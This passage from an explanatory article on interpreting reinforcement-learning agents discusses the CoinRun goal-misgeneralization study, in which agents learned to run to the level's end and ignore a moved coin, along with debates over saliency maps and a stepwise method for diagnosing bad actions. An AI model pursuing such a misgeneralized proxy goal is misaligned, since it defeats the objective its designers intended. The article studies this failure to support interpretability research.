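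There is also good evidence that the fault came from the coin's fixed position in training, because varying the position prevents it. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the higher the percentage, the less often the agents ran past the coin. One commenter on the forum post estimated from the chart that even 2% cut the problem to about a third, although the agents also died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. These experiments don't show what happens inside the network, which is what the maps were supposed to explain.

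### What the maps showed for the coin and the wall

Jbkjr and Langosco wanted to know whether only the policy ignored the moved coin or the value estimate did too. The two could differ because the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose actions. The researchers used the tools from Hilton's team and made three observations.

First, the coin had a positive attribution in an ordinary level but generally had none in the altered levels. Second, one direction clearly detected coins in ordinary levels, but when the researchers worked out new directions from the altered levels, coins turned up in several, often together with saws or coloured ground. They call this result "somewhat inconclusive" and suggest that how the network detects a coin depends on what surrounds it. Third, they followed the value estimate through one complete run. It possibly rose a little near the coin, and it rose much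 more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

They conclude that the policy and the value estimate had both come to favour the end of the level over the coin. The evidence about the policy is the agent's behaviour, while the maps concern only the value estimate. This difference is easy to overlook, as when Rohin Shah wrote in a summary posted under the article that the tools showed the *policy* and the value function paying much more attention to the wall than to the coin.

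The revised paper contains a stronger test of the value estimate. Koch and colleagues compared its average over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also drew gradient maps of the pixels, in which the wall was at least as bright as the coin. They write in the caption that the wall appears to matter more, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

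They then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin normally is. If the agent had been trying to reach the place it valued most, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. So even an accurate value map, with the wall as its brightest feature, would have been misleading about the policy, whose rule was closer to "keep moving right" than to "go to the wall".

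### Hilton's reply

Hilton commented on the forum post. He accepted the behavioural result, writing that there was "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he objected to the attribution experiment.

One objection was that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version. The later version lacks two grey squares in the top left corner of the screen that show, by their shade, how fast the agent is moving. The altered levels were therefore less familiar to the network than jbkjr and Langosco may have realised, and any change in the map could be due to the missing squares as well as to the moved coin.

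The earlier work gives a reason to take this seriously. Hilton's team had found that their coin direction also responded strongly to the square for horizontal speed when it was white, which meant the agent was running right at full speed. Removing the squares therefore removed something the coin direction responds to.

Another objection was that Jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to find the directions and to measure the attributions. The method keeps only the few most important directions, so it might have dropped a coin direction whose attribution was positive but weak. The coin would then look irrelevant on the map even though it still raised the value estimate a little.

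As a control, Hilton suggested finding the directions on ordinary levels and then using those same directions to measure attributions on the altered ones. Any fall in the coin's attribution would then be real rather than a result of drawing the map differently. He also mentioned that weights and maps were available for agents trained on either version of the game, so one could check the effect of the version separately.

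Hilton pointed out that even a real fall in attribution could have two causes. The lower part of the network might respond less to the coin, or the upper part might give that response less weight. Suppose that on ordinary levels the coin direction has an activity of 2 and each unit of activity adds 2 percentage points to the value estimate, for an attribution of 4 points. If the attribution is only 1 point on an altered level, the activity may have dropped to 0.5, meaning that the network barely detects a coin in the new place. Or the activity may still be 2 while each unit adds only half a point, meaning that the network detects the coin but gives it less weight in the value estimate. Hilton guessed that both were happening.

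He also warned that the patches used to name the directions show only the most extreme examples, so coins can appear in most of a direction's patches even if that direction gives coins little weight. This weakens the post's second observation, that several directions on the altered levels contained coins.

Neither jbkjr nor Langosco replied in the comments. The revised paper's comparison of 950 images avoids the objection about directions because it measures the value estimate itself. The comparison makes it more plausible that the coin has little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the network fails to detect the coin or detects it without using it.

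### What remained open

Moving the coin was enough to show that the policy failed, without any saliency maps. Hilton could therefore reject most of the attribution experiment and still agree about the failure. The maps were supposed to explain why the agent ran past the coin, and that question is unresolved.

Despite the failure, the original map may well be correct in showing that the coin raises the value estimate on ordinary levels. But that doesn't show that the policy's goal is to reach the coin.

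The network may not properly recognise a coin away from the end wall. Hilton's team had proposed that a network develops clear, recognisable features only for things that vary enough in training. Agents they trained on just 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but fewer than 65% of new ones, and the features the team examined in one of these agents picked out irrelevant background objects. The team describes the idea as highly unproven, partly because its ratings of the features were subjective. If the idea is right, training would do little to teach the network to recognise coins on their own, because the coin always appears beside the same kind of wall.

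Experiments on other agents show how one could find out. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found 11 channels in a maze-solving network whose activity tracks the cheese's position. The experimenters replaced this activity with activity recorded in a different maze. If the channels matter because they carry the cheese's position, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it was in the other maze, and replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place should rarely change its behavior. The results mostly fit these predictions, but same-position replacements sometimes changed the agent's move, so the channels also carried a little other information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a similarly strict standard to an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It counted an edit to the agent's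 internal plan as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the inferior route the edit was meant to produce.

In CoinRun, a researcher could record the activity of the coin direction at the end of an ordinary level, then insert that activity at the coin's position in a level where the agent normally runs past the coin. If the agent then went for the coin, its network had probably been failing to recognise it. If the agent still ran past, the policy had more likely never learned to use the coin, although the inserted activity might also have been too weak or in the wrong layer to affect the choice.

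## A sequence of tests for one disputed frame

A researcher with one puzzling frame needs to find out what decided the action and whether the action was a good one. Saulières divides methods for explaining a single action along similar lines, into those that score the features that led to the action and those that show the outcomes expected to follow from it. The five steps below use both kinds. They combine tests from separate papers and are not an established method, and nobody has measured how often they lead to the right verdict.

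The example is the maze agent with logits of 2.0 for left, 1.5 for right and 0.0 for stay. It goes left. Its saliency map is bright over the score display and almost dark over a ghost some way down the right-hand corridor.

### 1. State the claim

The claim should name a region, the chosen action and a rival action. For this frame, the claim is "the score display made the agent go left rather than right". A competing claim is that the ghost caused that choice.

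The choice of rival action matters because an object can determine the agent's preference between one pair of actions but not another. Blurring the ghost makes the agent prefer right to left, but left still scores 1.6 higher than stay, down from 2.0. The ghost therefore explains why the agent went left instead of right, but not why it went left instead of staying.

The researcher should also write down what would refute the claim and how large a loss would count as a mistake. In this game, the threshold is 40 points. Some wrong actions do much more harm than others. In the text-based cooking games that Li and colleagues used, 77 to 84% of wrong actions added at most one step to the task, while others made it impossible to finish.

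### 2. Recompute importance for the action margin

Next, the researcher redraws the map for the margin between left and right. As calculated earlier, the display scores 0 on this map and the ghost scores 0.8. This is some evidence that the display did not influence the choice between left and right, but blurring is an unnatural change, so the new map is best used to choose what to test next.

A saliency map of the value estimate cannot replace a map of the policy, as two examples in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* show. In a small grid world, the best move is always north, so knowing the row never changes what the agent should do. The row still gets a score of −0.5 in one position because it helps to predict the return. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every square scores zero, even the two opposing marks that force the agent to block. An agent that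 plays perfectly always draws, so no square changes the predicted result.

### 3. Replace the region with something natural

The researcher now sets the display to other scores that the agent could have at this point, redraws the screen and records the choice. The pellets already eaten carry the same information as the score, so they need changing too, both alone and together with the display. Finally, the researcher moves the ghost to ordinary positions outside the right-hand corridor. With ten versions of each change, the results might be:

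| What changes | Times out of 10 that the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| Score display | 0 |
| Eaten pellets | 0 |
| Display and pellets together | 0 |
| Ghost's position | 10 |

This is good evidence that the agent was responding to the ghost and not to the display. Ten versions is a small sample, though. If one score in five would have made the agent go right, ten scores picked at random would include none of those scores about 11% of the time.

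A small change to the frame is usually more informative than a drastic one. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar argument about refused loans. To explain why a lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, it is best to compare the applicant with someone who only just qualifies. Here, that means moving the ghost to the next corridor before trying a maze with no ghosts.

Some changes also alter which actions are possible. Removing a chess piece can make a move illegal, so Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal. If an edit to the maze closes the right-hand corridor, the margin between left and right is no longer meaningful.

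### 4. Force each action

This step is necessary whatever the replacements showed. The researcher restores the original frame and runs 200 rollouts that start with left and 200 that start with right, letting the agent choose every later move. Left returns 310 points on average and right returns 420, with a standard deviation of 150. The difference is 110, and its standard error is:

150 × √(2 / 200) = 15

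The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 81 to 139 points, well above the 40-point threshold for a mistake. The researcher chose going right as the rival action in step 1, so the difference isn't inflated by selecting whichever of several averages happened to be highest. If staying put returns less than going left or right, the regret of going left is about 110 points.

Moving left was a mistake because fruit worth 110 points was one step to the right. The ghost was too far away to be a danger, and the agent has never learned to take fruit into account when choosing a direction.

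In a second frame, the fruit lies one step to the left and everything else is the same. Since the fruit doesn't affect the network's output, the logits and the map are identical. The two averages swap, with 420 for left and 310 for right, so left is now the correct move. Nobody could use the map, or even a better one, to distinguish the two frames, because the network responds to both in the same way.

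Moving the fruit changes the best action, but the agent's choice stays the same. Li and colleagues found real cases of this in customer-service decisions by editing one field of a record so that company policy required a different action. Four models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22 to 57% of cases.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes the opposite case. At a junction where both turns lead to a shortest route, an agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign determines the turn, so a saliency map would be correct to highlight it, even though the sign doesn't improve the agent's performance.

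### 5. Correct the suspected cause

If the action was bad, the researcher needs a suspected cause and a prediction specific enough to fail. In the first frame, the suspected cause is that fruit was too rare in training. The correction is further training on levels with plenty of fruit, and a control agent gets the same amount of further training on ordinary levels. If the suspicion is right, the corrected agent should go right when the fruit is on the right and left when it is on the left. On new frames with a distant ghost to the right, the results might be:

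| Agent | Goes right when fruit is on the right | Goes right when fruit is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 12% |
| More ordinary training | 15% | 14% |
| More training with fruit | 88% | 9% |

These results would support the suspected cause. If the last row had been 88% and 85%, the agent would have stopped avoiding the ghost without learning about fruit, so it would get the first frame right and the second one wrong.

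Li and colleagues corrected suspected causes by adding information to a model's input. Adding the relevant facts helped JEV on the generated states, as adding its own answers had. Irrelevant facts in the same format lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the improvement came from the content, not the extra text. In simulated household tasks, relevant facts added only 5 percentage points, but telling JEV its next sub-goal added 16, so a lack of facts was not its main problem there.

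A correction can also do harm. In some of the household states, the agent had seen one object it needed but not another. Correct facts lowered Gemma's accuracy on these states from 66% to 34%, because a list of unsearched places directed it away from the object it had already seen. A failed correction therefore doesn't rule out the suspected cause. A successful one doesn't prove it either, since the retrained network is a new policy. Where possible, editing the original network, as in the CoinRun experiments, is a more direct test.

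### From results to a verdict

The table applies to the claim that the highlighted region decided the action. If the claim is instead that a dark region had no effect, the answers in the first column swap places.

| Do natural replacements reverse the choice? | Regret | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Negligible, even when the cue stops indicating the best action | Neither failed, and the viewer expected the wrong thing |
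| Yes | Negligible here, but large when the cue stops indicating the best action | Policy failure: a good action that rests on a fragile cue |
| Yes | Large | Policy failure |
| No, alone or with redundant cues | Negligible here and in altered games | Explanation failure |
| No, alone or with redundant cues | Large here or in altered games | Both |
| Only together with another cue | Any | Explanation failure if the claim was that the region decided alone; regret settles the policy |
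| It depends on the replacement | Any | Explanation undecided; regret settles the policy |
| Any | Too uncertain to call | Policy undecided; the replacements settle the explanation |

For the claim about the score display, the verdict on the first maze frame is "both", meaning an explanation failure and a policy failure. The explanation failure came from misreading the saliency map, not from an error in calculating it. A claim that the ghost decided the action would have been correct, and the verdict would then have been a policy failure only.

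The second frame is easier to misjudge because the agent made the best move for the wrong reason. It went left to avoid a harmless ghost, and the fruit happened to be on that side, so regret in that frame makes the policy look sound. Once the researcher moves the fruit to the right, regret rises to 110 and the verdict becomes "both" here as well. The same check detects a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle. After finding negligible regret, a researcher should therefore change the game so that the cue identified in step 3 no longer indicates the best action, then measure regret again.

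A result of "both" doesn't mean that one failure caused the other. Li and colleagues similarly warn that when a model gets a fact wrong and then acts wrongly, the wrong fact may have had nothing to do with the action.

### Without a simulator

Recorded play can replace some of step 3. One claim in the survey by Atrey and colleagues concerned two Atari states that differed only in the displayed score. The evidence for the claim was that the saliency map highlighted the score. Comparing the agent's logits in the two states would have tested the claim directly, without a simulator.

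Atrey and colleagues also point out that a missing correlation is strong evidence against a causal effect. If the agent goes left equally often whichever side the ghost is on, the ghost's position probably doesn't affect its choice, unless the ghost has opposite effects in different parts of the maze that cancel out. Together, matched frames, missing correlations and careful image edits can justify a provisional conclusion that the explanation failed.

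The decision is harder to judge. If the agent samples its actions, it will sometimes have moved to the right in similar frames, and the researcher can compare the returns that followed each action. A difference of 110 points with a standard deviation of 150 reaches two standard errors with about 15 games per action, though in practice more games would be needed because similar frames are not identical. If the agent always takes its preferred action, there are no such returns to compare. An expert's opinion or the rules of the game may still show that a move was bad. Otherwise the policy verdict is "undecided".

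### Several small influences

Sometimes no single object determines the action. Suppose the margin for left is −0.25 with none of five objects on the screen, and each object adds 0.15. With all five, the margin is 0.5. Removing any one leaves it at 0.35, and the agent changes direction only when four are gone.

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 seats and one of 2. Any two parties form a majority, so a bill that all three support still passes if one drops out. Each party's Shapley value is one third, even though one has only 2 seats.

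In the maze, a claim that any one object drove the action is an explanation failure, while a map that shades all five equally is correct. The researcher can still say that each object added 0.15 to the margin and that removing any four reverses the choice. Finding such a group takes more computation as the number of objects grows, since five objects can be present or absent in 32 combinations and 20 objects in over a million. If the researcher has tried only a few likely groups and none reverses the choice, the explanation is undecided, but regret is no harder to measure than before.

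### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

The claim from step 1 usually determines which measure counts. Replacing the ghost tests the claim that "the ghost made the agent go left rather than right", and a poor sufficiency score wouldn't refute it. If nobody can say what the map was meant to show, whether it is faithful in general stays undecided, but each specific claim can still be judged.

Knowing an explanation's purpose doesn't always settle how to judge it. Shanklin and colleagues consider letters that tell loan applicants why they were refused. Ranking each factor by how much correcting it alone would help seems to suit letters meant to help people improve their applications, but it gives no credit to either of two factors when each is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one achieves nothing. In such a case, a researcher should report the results of both measures and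 call the explanation undecided.

### Replacements that are themselves unfamiliar

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* distinguishes two ways of filling in a hidden feature. The first ignores the rest of the scene, which can produce combinations that never occur. The second draws only values that fit what is still visible, so the scenes look natural, but it can't separate two cues that always agree. In Pong, moving the ball without the opponent's paddle creates an unfamiliar screen. Moving both looks natural, but if the agent then changes its action, the researcher learns only that at least one of the two matters, but not which.

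Control edits help show how much of a response comes from the unfamiliarity of the edited input. Li and colleagues made matched pairs of edits to household tasks, one that changed the correct action and one that didn't. OpenAI's Decisions system changed its choice after 64% of the relevant edits but also after 20% of the irrelevant ones, so part of its response was instability. In Pong, the researcher could make changes that are as unfamiliar as the ball edit to parts of the screen that shouldn't matter. If these reverse the choice as often as moving the ball does, the test leaves open whether the explanation is right. If they rarely do, and several quite different replacements for the ball all reverse the choice, the ball probably did decide the move. The rollouts in step 4 start from the unaltered frame, so unfamiliar replacements don't affect the judgment of whether the action was good.
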